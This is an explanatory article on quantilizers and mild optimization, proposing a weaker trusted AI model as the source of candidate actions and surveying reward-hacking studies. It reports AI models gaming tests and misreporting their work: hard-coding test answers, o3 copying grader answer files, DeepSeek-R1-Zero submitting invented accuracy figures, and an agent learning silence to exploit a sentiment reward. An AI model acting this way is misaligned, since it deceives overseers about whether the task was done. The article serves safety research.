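# Using a weaker, trusted AI model as the source of candidate actions in mild optimization

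## What quantilizing is, and how a weaker model enters it

Mild optimization means choosing a good action without trying as hard as possible to find the best one. Designers rank a system's possible actions by a measure that rarely captures everything they want, so an action can reach the top of the ranking because of what the measure leaves out. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the quantilizer, a precisely defined mild optimizer that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a pool of actions people already have reason to trust. Taylor suggested filling the pool with human actions. A later idea is to fill it with the outputs of a weaker AI model, one that is older, smaller or less heavily trained than the best available, on the grounds that such a model is unlikely to produce the actions its designers fear.

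### A coding task with one faulty test

Suppose a company has an AI coding agent repair a function that computes delivery dates, and scores each repair by running twelve tests. The expected answer for one test, which involves a leap year, is wrong, so a correct repair passes only eleven. A repair that stores the twelve expected answers and returns them for the test inputs passes all twelve, but is useless for every other date. The agent writes 1,000 candidate repairs, of which 300 are correct, 10 store the answers and 690 fail several tests. If the company ships the candidate with the highest score, it will ship one of the 10 that store the answers.

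An exploit is an output, like those ten, that scores well while violating what the designers wanted, whether or not the model intended it. A single exploit among the thousand would have been enough to spoil the result, and asking for more candidates makes an exploit more likely. An exploit can outscore honest work because its score is limited only by the tests, not by what the task allows.

For dialogue or creative writing, developers often score candidates with a reward model instead of a test suite. A reward model is a network trained to predict which outputs people would prefer, and developers return the output with the highest predicted reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe how this method selects poor outputs with a high predicted reward when the number of candidates is large. *From Curiosity to Caution*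 (2026) traces the weakness to reward models that are accurate only on typical outputs. Choosing the highest predicted reward then partly selects for the outputs that the model overestimates most.

### The definition and the e/q bound

A quantilizer needs a base distribution and a scorer. The base distribution gives the probability of each candidate output before any selection. In the example, these are the coding agent's own output probabilities when it receives the repair task. The scorer ranks the candidates and can be a test suite, a reward model or another AI model. A quantilizer with fraction q returns a random output from the top fraction q of the base distribution, as ranked by the scorer. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over everything the base can produce.

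With q = 0.1, the top tenth of the thousand repairs consists of the 10 exploits and 90 of the correct repairs, so the company has a 10% chance of shipping an exploit.

That 10% is also the worst that could have happened, and the proof takes two lines. Write D(a) for the probability of an output a in the base, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and e for the exploit rate, the probability that one unselected output is an exploit. Then:

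Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every output a

chance of an exploit = sum of Q(a) over all exploits ≤ (sum of D(a) over all exploits)/q = e/q

The inequality for single outputs follows from the definition. Outputs above the cut had a total probability of q and now have a total probability of 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely, while outputs below the cut drop to zero. An output that straddles the cut gets the remaining probability, and Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this is also at most D(a)/q.

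With e = 1% and q = 0.1, the bound is 10%. The example reaches this bound because every exploit is at the very top of the ranking. If some exploits had scored badly, the actual figure would be lower. The bound doesn't depend on the quality of the scorer because it already allows for the worst case, in which the scorer ranks all the exploits first.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they act in, compares the base to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even though no particular apple is known to be safe. The same work warns that adjusting the risk level seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until a failure that may be sudden. The coding example follows this pattern. At q = 0.3, the average selected repair passes 11.03 tests, and 3.3% of selected repairs are exploits. At q = 0.1, the average is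 11.1 tests, and 10% are exploits. At q = 0.01, the company sees a perfect score of 12, but every selected repair is an exploit, and the bound has reached 100%, so it no longer excludes anything.

### Taylor's theorem and Carey's condition

Taylor's own version of the bound applies to any hidden cost of an output that the scorer misses. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, says that the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of drawing from the base, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Exploits are the special case in which an exploit has a cost of 1 and anything else has a cost of 0, and there the bound is e/q. The version with costs is more useful when exploits differ in severity, because an exploit rate counts a hard-coded answer and a deleted database equally.

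Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any procedure that keeps expected cost within 1/q times the base's, however the costs are distributed across outputs. The proof assumes the designers know only that the hidden costs are never negative and that their average in the base is low. Since all of the cost might fall on one output, the procedure can't make any output more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base. The best strategy is then to raise the top-ranked outputs to that limit until the probabilities sum to one and give the rest zero, which is what a quantilizer does.

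Many natural alternatives fail this test. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent maximizing a weighted sum of score and resemblance to the base tends to settle on one fixed action, and if that action has the hidden harm, the loss has no limit. But quantilizing is optimal only if the designers don't know where the hidden harm lies. A company that knows its exploits contain the tests' expected answers can discard any repair that contains them, and it will do better than a quantilizer that treats every output as equally suspect.

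The guarantee on overall performance holds only if there is an upper limit on the part of an action's value that the scorer does not measure. Carey splits an action's true value into an explicit reward, which the scorer measures, and an implicit reward, which it does not. The base is adequate to degree k if its average implicit reward is at least −k. If the base meets this condition and no action's implicit reward exceeds c, the expected true value under quantilizing is at least the average score of the selected actions, minus k/q, minus c(1 − q)/q.

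Rare hidden benefits can make a bad base look adequate. Suppose one output in a hundred from the base carries a hidden benefit of 1,000, and each of the others carries a hidden loss of 10. The average is then 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. But if a quantilizer's top tenth contains none of the outputs with the benefit, it loses 10 every time. The example still works with a larger benefit and a larger loss. Carey's theorems also cover the other cases, in which quantilizing is no longer the best choice.

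| Limits on the unscored reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizing | Average score of selected actions − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c, no upper limit | Taking the top-scoring action or imitating the base, whichever guarantee is higher | Top score − c, or average base score − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating the base | Average base score − k |

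The e/q bound on the frequency of exploits does not need Carey's condition, because large benefits elsewhere do not reduce the number of exploits. The condition matters for assessing the system's overall performance. It seems reasonable for the delivery-date function, since a repair can hardly be vastly better than its test score suggests. *When to use quantilization* expresses more doubt about general autonomous tasks, where actions can have large and complicated downstream effects, and a model that puts no limit on how good or bad those effects can be fits better. On Carey's account, quantilizing suits a task only if doing somewhat better than the human demonstrator is enough and everything important shows up in either the score or the demonstrations. The system must also not make large unseen benefits rarer, and the score must rise steeply enough to justify departing from plain imitation.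 Carey left open whether any important real task meets all these conditions.

According to MIRI's announcement, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Best-of-n obeys the same kind of bound

Developers who select among a language model's outputs usually use best-of-n, which is simpler than quantilizing. They draw n outputs and return the one with the highest score. This can return an exploit only if at least one of the n draws is an exploit. If each draw has a chance e of being an exploit, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − e)^n, which is at most n times e. For e = 1%, the chance is 9.6% with ten draws and 63% with a hundred, while the upper bounds are 10% and 100%.

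The same ceiling applies to each individual output, which best-of-n can make at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training a model to reproduce the results of best-of-n, derives the exact probability of returning a given output as its base probability times a sum of n terms, one for each place in the sequence of draws where the output could first appear. Each term is a product of probabilities, so it is at most 1 and the sum is at most n. The corresponding limit for a quantilizer is 1/q.

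Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer therefore have the same ceiling of ten, but the quantilizer selects better outputs on average. If no two outputs tie, its result is on average at the 95th percentile of the base, compared with about the 91st for best-of-10. In roughly 35% of cases, all ten draws fall outside the top tenth, so best-of-10 returns an output the quantilizer would have rejected. This difference is an example of Taylor's theorem.

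One can close the gap by drawing a larger sample, for example 100 outputs, and returning one of the ten best at random. On average the sample contains 100 × e exploits, and each has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, so the chance of returning an exploit is again at most 10e, or e/q with q = 0.1. Best-of-10 is the smallest version of this procedure, drawing ten outputs and returning the best one. Sriraman and Block prove that, under mild conditions on the model and the scorer, best-of-n with a properly tuned n is optimal for win rate, which is how often its output beats a comparison output.

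### Where the base distribution was to come from

All of this assumes that we already have a base distribution. MIRI's announcement gives human behaviour as an example, with actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. A quantilizer with this base is a compromise between a human and a maximizer. If the task is to cure cancer, a plan that lowers cancer rates by increasing some other fatal illness might score well, but hardly any human would propose it, so a quantilizer would seldom choose it. The announcement acknowledges that much depends on how the distribution is specified. *Embedded Agency* raises the obvious difficulty of obtaining a trusted distribution; nobody can write down the probability of every action a person might take.

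In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn proposed learning the distribution instead. The generative model here is a language model trained on human-written text. Given a prompt describing a good person who wants to accomplish the task, the model writes continuations, each of which is a sample from an approximate distribution over what such a person would do.

Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more powerful than its generative model only to the extent that it is more dangerous. A single draw from the model is about as safe as a random good person and no more capable. It is unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are rare in the base distribution. Drawing many times and keeping the best makes rare outputs more likely to be chosen. Some of them might be the work of a brilliant biologist on their best day,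 but others might come from the model playing a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant biologist.

Another drawback of quantilizing is the computation it requires. Selecting the top tenth takes about ten draws and provides 3.3 bits of selection, while ten bits take about a thousand draws. Jermyn suspected that the money would be better spent on training a bigger model for longer.

The arithmetic partly supports this argument. The factor 1/q limits the probability of good outputs exactly as it limits that of bad ones. If s is the success rate, the probability that one unselected output truly does the task, then no quantilizer can raise it above s/q. But both limits are upper bounds, and a scorer that happens to rank exploits low will increase successes while removing exploits. A gain in power has to bring the full loss of safety only where the scorer ranks exploits high, as the faulty test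 suite does.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objected that Jermyn had made the wrong comparison, because a quantilizer is meant to be safer than non-generative models when the base is safe and light filtering is enough. The commenter worried less about the statistical trade-off than about a base that was unsafe from the start. Another comment held that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the hidden harm of every action. The theorems require only that the average harm in the base be low. Carey's version does require an upper limit, but on hidden benefits.

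A model of humans can also differ from the humans it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this gap for a close relative of quantilizing, the penalty that keeps a language model near its base model during reinforcement learning (training by reward). The paper uses "trusted" to mean only that one can rely on a policy to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. It shows that staying close to a predictive model of a trusted policy does not ensure staying close to the policy itself. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has too little data to rule out actions the human would never take, so it has to give them some probability, which optimization can then amplify. If a human has an exploit rate of zero and an imitator has a rate of 0.5%, quantilizing at q = 0.1 gives a bound of 5% with the imitator, compared with zero with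 the human.

Forum commenters later treated a language model's own outputs as the base. In one commenter's sketch, the designers start with a language model they think is safe, estimate the cut-off score by sampling, and discard outputs below it, or simply use best-of-n. Another commenter considered a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and expected it to perform too poorly to be very useful. When the model's outputs are the base, the e in the bound is the model's own exploit rate, which people can estimate by sampling outputs and inspecting them. The proof then no longer depends on the gap between human and imitator, though that gap may still affect how low e is.

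Using a weaker model also makes the quantilizer easier to build. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, calls the idea more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. A commenter on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. For single outputs of moderate length, sampling candidates and sorting them can replace training.

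### The weak-model version

Deliberately choosing a weaker model as the base is a small extension of this idea, but no paper appears to set it out in full. Taylor and Carey prove their theorems with human behaviour in mind. Jermyn and the commenters discuss language models but don't work out how using a weaker or stronger one would change the result. Work on best-of-n tends to take the model as given and improve how responses are selected. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the estimated reward of responses when the estimate is uncertain, and Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalizes candidates the model was unlikely to produce.

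The weak model receives the task and writes several candidates. A scorer, which may be a much stronger model, ranks them, and the system returns one at random from the top fraction q. The strong model writes none of the candidates, so it can affect the result only through the ranking, whatever loopholes it could have found on its own. The bound e/q limits the damage that a bad ranking can do.

The proposal assumes that the weak model's exploit rate on the tasks in question is low, both in absolute terms and compared with the strong model's, and that its best outputs are good enough to be worth selecting. The choice of q links these assumptions. If the weak model's exploit rate e is 1% and the user accepts at most a 5% chance of an exploit, q must be at least 0.2 for the guarantee to hold. Selection can then multiply the model's success rate by at most five, so a model that succeeds 15% of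 the time could reach at most 75%, and one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts could reach at most 0.5%.

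## What it means to trust a model's outputs

The bound e/q depends on the weak model only through its exploit rate e. People who call a model "trusted" may mean that it can't find the exploit, doesn't seek it, or doesn't produce it by accident. Here, a model seeks exploits if training has taught it to favour outputs that raise the score at the expense of the task.

A quantilizer ranks outputs without any information about how the model produced them. If ten repairs in a thousand store the test answers, e is 1%, whether the coding agent was trying to fool the tests or mistook the expected answers for a lookup table it was meant to use. All three claims therefore have to hold. Lack of skill rules out the exploits that are beyond the model. For the rest, e is low only if the model neither aims at them nor produces them by accident.

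*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines safety hacking as a selection procedure returning an unsafe output that a learned safety check has accepted, regardless of the model's intent. The risk depends on how often the base model produces such outputs and how high the learned reward gets among them.

Accidental harm can be common. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely and committed safety violations in 10.3% of cases. In a setting with under-responsive dynamics, choosing the top-scoring of 75 candidates reduced violations to 7.8%, and a softer selection rule reduced them to 5.2%. The ranking included a safety score, which probably lowered the rank of many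 dangerous movements. It does not lower the rank of dangerous movements that the scorer overlooks, and selection may favour those.

Writers also disagree on how reliable a trusted base must be. Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, wants a base that can be sampled many times without producing a bad output. *Embedded Agency* requires only, as the theorems do, that the average error be below a known threshold. A base that produces exploits 1% of the time (e = 1%) fails Jermyn's test, but a quantilizer using it with q = 0.5 returns an exploit at most 2% of the time.

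### Exploits that need skill and exploits that don't

Storing twelve expected answers takes a few lines of code, but breaking into the server that holds the tests takes a chain of steps, such as finding a reachable machine, identifying a flaw in it, writing a working attack and locating the right file. Suppose the chain has ten steps. A model that manages each step half the time completes the chain about once in a thousand attempts, and a weaker model that manages each step 20% of the time completes it about once in ten million. The weaker model therefore succeeds at the break-in roughly ten thousand times less often, but it succeeds at a one-step exploit of the same difficulty per step only two and a half times less often.

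Many known exploits need no skill. Carey cites simulated creatures that evolved to maximize their walking speed and did so by growing large legs and falling over. In one of Carey's own experiments, designers wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward. The trained agent leaned forward and fell, as a clumsy robot would without any training.

A model's weakness is therefore a reason to expect few high-skill exploits, but it doesn't rule out low-skill ones. The environment also affects how much skill an exploit needs. A password in a readable file can reduce a break-in to a single step, and a weak model may be able to copy a published attack that it couldn't have devised. Whether weaker models produce fewer low-skill exploits in practice needs to be measured, especially on tasks that are too hard for them to do honestly.

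### A base that knows nothing

Weakness alone doesn't make a base safe. If it did, the safest base would be one with no knowledge, such as one that writes computer programs by tossing a coin for each bit. Almost all of its programs would be junk, and it would almost never produce a working cyberattack.

In 2021, a LessWrong contributor argued that a quantilizer whose base distribution consists of programs generated by coin tosses is equivalent to an optimizer with a limit on the length of its output. If the encoding marks where each program ends, coin tosses produce any particular n-bit program with probability about 2^−n. The best program of at most n bits therefore makes up at least about that fraction of the base distribution, so a quantilizer with q = 2^−n must return something that scores at least as well.

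The other half of the argument uses a fixed pseudo-random list of programs. About one in 2^n of them is in the top fraction 2^−n, so the first few multiples of 2^n entries almost certainly include one. Writing down its position takes slightly more than n bits. An optimizer allowed to output that many bits can specify this program, so it will choose this one or something better. The quantilizer and the optimizer therefore perform equally well, up to a constant number of bits.

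For n = 1,000, the quantilizer does about as well as an optimizer that picks the best possible 125-byte message. The base's tiny exploit rate offers no protection because its success rate is also tiny, and getting useful work out of it requires a q so small that e/q no longer rules anything out. The ratio that matters is e/s, the number of exploits per success. If the shortest program that stores the twelve test answers is 20 bits shorter than the shortest correct repair, the random base is about a million times as likely to produce the program that stores the answers, which also passes one more test than the repair.

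The argument assumes a rich space of strategies, in which a short program can describe a complicated plan. It also ignores how many samples the system would need, since even a billion draws provide only 30 bits of selection. Nobody would run this system, but the lesson is worth taking seriously because, as *Embedded Agency* argues, a sufficiently rich search space is bound to contain adversarial strategies. Those that come from the system's own optimization appear only once that optimization is powerful enough.

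*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a related result for quantilizers with a uniform base. If one set of outcomes contains several copies of a smaller set, then for most ways of assigning utilities the quantilizer is at least as likely to choose from the larger set. The paper only conjectures that the result extends to some non-uniform bases, which must give every outcome in the larger set at least as much probability as any in the smaller one. The paper therefore provides little evidence about using a language model as the base, because a language model's probabilities follow no such pattern.

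Readers of the 2021 argument replied that how safe or capable a quantilizer is depends on its base distribution. If the base is random motor commands, a coffee robot will twitch on the floor. If the base is people steering the robot with a joystick, it might make coffee half the time, and a quantilizer that copies the best quarter of their attempts would do better with only two bits of selection. The human base works because people already know a lot about making coffee. A weak language model can be a useful base for the same reason, provided it has learned much more about ordinary work than about exploits.

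### Sampling the base exactly

A weak model has a practical advantage over the human base that Taylor had in mind. Its developers can draw as many outputs as they like for the actual prompt and compute the probability of each one. With humans, they have only a record of past actions and must train an imitator to cover situations missing from that record.

Carey's experiments show how indirect this is. They used 901 recorded human attempts at driving a simulated car up a hill, 3,835 at a hopping task and 380 games of video pinball. Carey built quantilizers by training small networks to imitate the best-scoring attempts. They beat agents that maximized the flawed reward on all three tasks. In theory they should have done best at pinball, but at pinball and on the hill they did somewhat worse than imitating all the attempts. Carey names two errors that may undermine the guarantee in practice.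 The quantilizer has only samples from the human base, and it only approximates the selection it is supposed to make.

Imitating a human can also make an AI less competent. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a human and an AI that can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't use the human's method. When the AI imitates the human, it usually fails, so quantilizing over the imitation rarely yields a solution unless the selection is very strict. A weak model can itself serve as the base, so no competence is lost through imitation. Its success rate may be low, but developers can measure it directly.

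### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Cohen and colleagues study agents that maximize reward while staying close to an imitator, which serves as the base. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one divides the probability of each behaviour under the agent by its probability under the base, takes the natural logarithm, and averages over the agent's behaviour. The unit is the nat. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base does once in about 22,000 tries. A quantilizer's divergence from its base is at most ln(1/q), which is 2.3 nats for q = 0.1.

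An agent can diverge greatly from a human even when both diverge little from an imitator of that human. In the earlier example, the human never produces an exploit and the imitator does so 0.5% of the time. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, and the human's divergence from the imitator is about 0.005 nats. But the agent's divergence from the human is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the human never does. Training an imitator typically makes only the human's divergence from the imitator small.

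The paper's main theorem is about new situations. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the human and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts that the human will pursue near-maximal reward. Both have made the same predictions so far, so past data can't distinguish between them.

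The variant's program needs only Δ more bits than the original, mainly to describe the event and the reward and to search for a good policy, so the imitator gives it at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Once the event occurs, an agent can follow the variant for the rest of its existence for a one-time penalty of about Δ bits, no matter how safely the human would have behaved. Collecting more data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

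Cohen and colleagues tested for this effect using Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. An agent played a teacher and received a reward when another model rated the student's replies as positive in sentiment. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the base. With a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the agent got this result only some of the time.

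GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would show a teacher who keeps silent like this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. They ran only a handful of experiments, and they acknowledge that the systems were too weak to show the full failure their theory describes.

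Sampling directly from a trusted weak model removes the gap between imitator and original, but the rest of the argument still applies. A language model gives some probability to simple, odd behaviour that no human demonstrated, and this probability counts towards e whenever the behaviour scores well. The Mixtral agent had exact access to its base model and still learned to stay silent, because its budget was large enough to allow it. A weaker base model would probably also have given silence some probability, since staying silent takes no skill. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is safer because it can make such behaviour at most ten times as likely as under the base model.

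Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it defers to a human. With high probability, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the human would, so requiring an optimizer to stay close to the imitator is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the human. Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate such an imitator efficiently. Sampling directly from the weak model avoids that problem, but someone still has to show that the model's exploit rate is low.

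### What it costs to measure trust

Suppose inspectors examine N independent outputs and find no exploits. If the true exploit rate is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e)^N. That chance falls to 5% when e is about 3/N, so the inspectors can say with 95% confidence that e is below about 3/N.

A company that uses q = 0.001 and wants to keep the bound e/q under 1% needs e to be below 0.00001. Checking this takes about 300,000 clean samples. The table also covers milder selection and assumes that inspecting an output takes one minute.

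| Fraction q | Highest e that keeps e/q at 1% | Clean samples needed | Inspection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person about two and a half years full-time. If the company finds a single exploit, it needs about 474,000 samples instead of 300,000 to support the same claim.

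These numbers also assume that inspection catches every exploit. If inspectors miss half of all exploits at random, the company needs twice as many samples. If they always miss one type of exploit, more samples won't reveal it. An automated detector may miss the same exploits as the scorer, and selection favours those exploits. Using a weak model may help because inspectors are more likely to recognize a simple exploit, such as a stored test answer, than a sophisticated attack.

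The average of e can be low even when e is dangerously high on one task. Suppose e is 0.9% on one task in a thousand and zero on all the others. The average is 0.0009%, which meets the company's requirement. But on that one task, there are more than enough exploits to fill the top 0.1%, so if the scorer ranks them first, the system will return an exploit every time.

Measuring e separately for every task would avoid this problem, but it would also make the estimate unnecessary. Selection at q = 0.001 needs about 1,000 candidates per task, and certifying the task needs 300 times as many, or about 300,000. A company that had inspected that many outputs with a perfect detector could return the best one that passed. Measuring e is therefore useful only if one set of samples covers many later tasks, and the guarantee is then only as good as the resemblance between those tasks and the sampled ones.

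High-skill exploits can be tested for with fewer trials. If a break-in requires three difficult steps, evaluators can give the model 300 attempts at each step, with the earlier steps already done for it. If every attempt fails, the model's success rate at each step is probably below 1%, which would put its chance of completing all three below about one in a million. This takes 900 trials, while showing the same thing directly would take three million samples without a break-in. The method doesn't work for low-skill exploits because they have no chain of difficult steps to test.

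## Whether weaker models exploit loopholes less often

Finding out how often a model produces exploits that take little skill requires giving it tasks and counting the exploits. Researchers did this for more than twenty models in 2025 and 2026, and their results depend on what makes a model "weaker". A weaker model may have fewer parameters (the numbers set during training), an earlier release date, or less reinforcement learning. Models tend to differ in several of these ways at once, so most comparisons leave some doubt about which one mattered.

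### Smaller models

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models of different sizes on programming-contest problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete test suite. Models could pass it without solving the problem by using any of three tricks, such as returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The researchers used a complete suite, which did not affect the rewards, to check which solutions worked. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete suite and below 10% on the complete one.

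Among three models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the larger ones produced a higher share of hacks. At the end of training, hacks made up 8% of the output of the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. Across three families, including Qwen2.5, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up between 45% and 50%. Every model had the same training budget.

These rates come from models after training that rewarded hacking. They measure how readily a model of each size learns to exploit a flawed test suite. They can't be used as e in the bound e/q, because a company looking for a trusted base would try to avoid such training. The 14-billion-parameter model produced mostly honest solutions early in training. Its pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 49% around step 100, and hacks stayed above a quarter of its output only from about step 164. By the end, the pass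 rate had fallen to 12%. A copy saved at step 100 would be the same size as the final model but have four times its pass rate and far fewer hacks.

Beigi and colleagues link the smallest model's low rate of hacking to a missing ability to recognize and explain hacks. They showed each model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether the code solved the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it could pass the tests while failing the task. Two other AI models graded the answers. The smallest model answered all three questions well for 10% of the hacks, compared with 62% and 78% for the two larger models. In the 14-billion-parameter model, this score rose about 40 training steps before hacking did.

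Another, simpler reason may be that a model that never stumbles on a trick is never rewarded for it, so reinforcement learning cannot strengthen the trick. Both explanations suggest that the smallest model rarely produced these tricks before training either, as the weak-model proposal requires. But the 14-billion-parameter model also hacked rarely at first, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer the smaller of two models if neither has trained on a flawed reward.

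The step from 7 to 14 billion parameters may also look larger than it is. The 14-billion model had gone through instruction tuning, a stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, but the paper's score of 62% on the three questions for the 7-billion model is for the untuned version. The tuned version of the 7-billion model scored 74% and hacked more than 48% of the time, so part of the difference in hacking probably comes from tuning rather than size.

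### Models with less reinforcement learning

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 released models without training them further. The rates are much closer to the e of a quantilizer, since they describe models as a company would find them. Each model worked in a closed environment with a command line, a Python interpreter and file access. The tasks came from four families: building a data pipeline, searching logs for the cause of a fault, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. The instructions described the work and didn't mention exploits or monitoring.

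Each task could be done honestly, but the environment also contained shortcuts like those often found in real evaluation systems. One log task takes about eight tool calls to solve honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

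Fixed rules applied to the logs flagged exploits, whether or not the final answer was right. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed with three of the labels. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

| Developer | Model | Tasks completed correctly | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% |
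| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 83.2% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI | o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% |
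| OpenAI | o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |

The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair because they have the same architecture, pretraining and number of parameters (671 billion), so size can't explain the difference in their exploit rates. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was about 23 times as high as V3's, with 95% confidence intervals of 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero and 0.1% to 2.6% for V3. The gap was at least 11.7 percentage points in every task family.

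For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, V3's exploit rate of 0.6% gives an upper bound of 6% on the quantilizer's exploit rate, or 26% using the upper end of V3's interval. R1-Zero's rate gives a bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing. V3's success rate is only 3.4 points lower than R1-Zero's.

Thaman cautions that the two models differ in their whole post-training pipeline, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. R1-Zero also skipped the stage of learning from example answers, which may explain some of its exploits. A model trained with both stages might exploit loopholes at any rate between those of the two models.

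OpenAI's models show the same pattern. GPT-4o, a general chat model, exploited loopholes 0.9% of the time, while o1 and the other models post-trained mainly with reinforcement learning on reasoning did so 6.8% to 11.8% of the time. OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had exploit rates about eight and nine times that of GPT-4o. A small model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning is therefore a doubtful choice as the source of candidate actions.

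Thaman finds a difference in the same direction at all four developers, but two of the four pairs are weaker evidence than they look. Google's Flash is smaller than Pro as well as less focused on reasoning. The Anthropic pair fits only because Thaman classes the older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the more reasoning-focused of the two.

DeepSeek-V3 can list a folder and copy a file, so lack of skill can't explain its low exploit rate. The difference between it and its sibling model seems to come from what training has taught them to favour. Where models revealed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was quicker. Training that rewards passing results would likely teach models to look for the quickest way to get them.

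A base model can be capable and still avoid exploiting loopholes. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks and had no recorded exploits, while o3 completed nearly as many but exploited loopholes 11.8% of the time. Across the 13 models, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate is only about 0.26.

How often a model exploits loopholes probably depends more on what is rewarded than on how much reinforcement learning the model has had. Beigi and colleagues continued training their 14-billion-parameter model from about step 180, when 40% of its outputs were hacks, using the complete test suite as the reward. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later reached 3%. In a separate run with random rewards, the rate fell to between 4% and 7%.

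Training on accurate tests didn't remove what the model had learned. Its answers to the three questions about hacks stayed as good as before. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A model retrained this way could still serve as a base, but anyone who trains it further would have to measure its exploit rate again.

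### What a rate of zero can show

Thaman ran 40 independent task instances per model, ten from each task family, and recorded no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. By the 3/N rule, finding no exploits in 40 instances shows with 95% confidence only that a model's exploit rate is below about 7.5%.

Thaman gives a much lower limit of 1.3% because the paper counts every separately scored step as an observation. Each family has six steps, so if every instance includes all of them, there are 240 observations and the rule gives 3/240, or 1.25%. This is right if the steps are independent. But steps built from the same data probably resemble one another, and a model that ignores the grader's files in one step is likely to ignore them in the next. If so, the real limit is between 1.3% and 7.5%. At q = 0.1, the guarantee is then between 13% and 75%, far above the 1% target, which would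 take 3,000 clean samples.

The small nonzero rates need caution too. With ten instances of six steps, each family has 60 observations, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. Yet the paper lists rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3 in the individual families. The stated sample can't produce nonzero rates that low, so a difference like that between 0.6% and 0.9% means very little. Thaman also advises against ranking models whose intervals overlap. This problem affects the large gap between V3 and R1-Zero much less.

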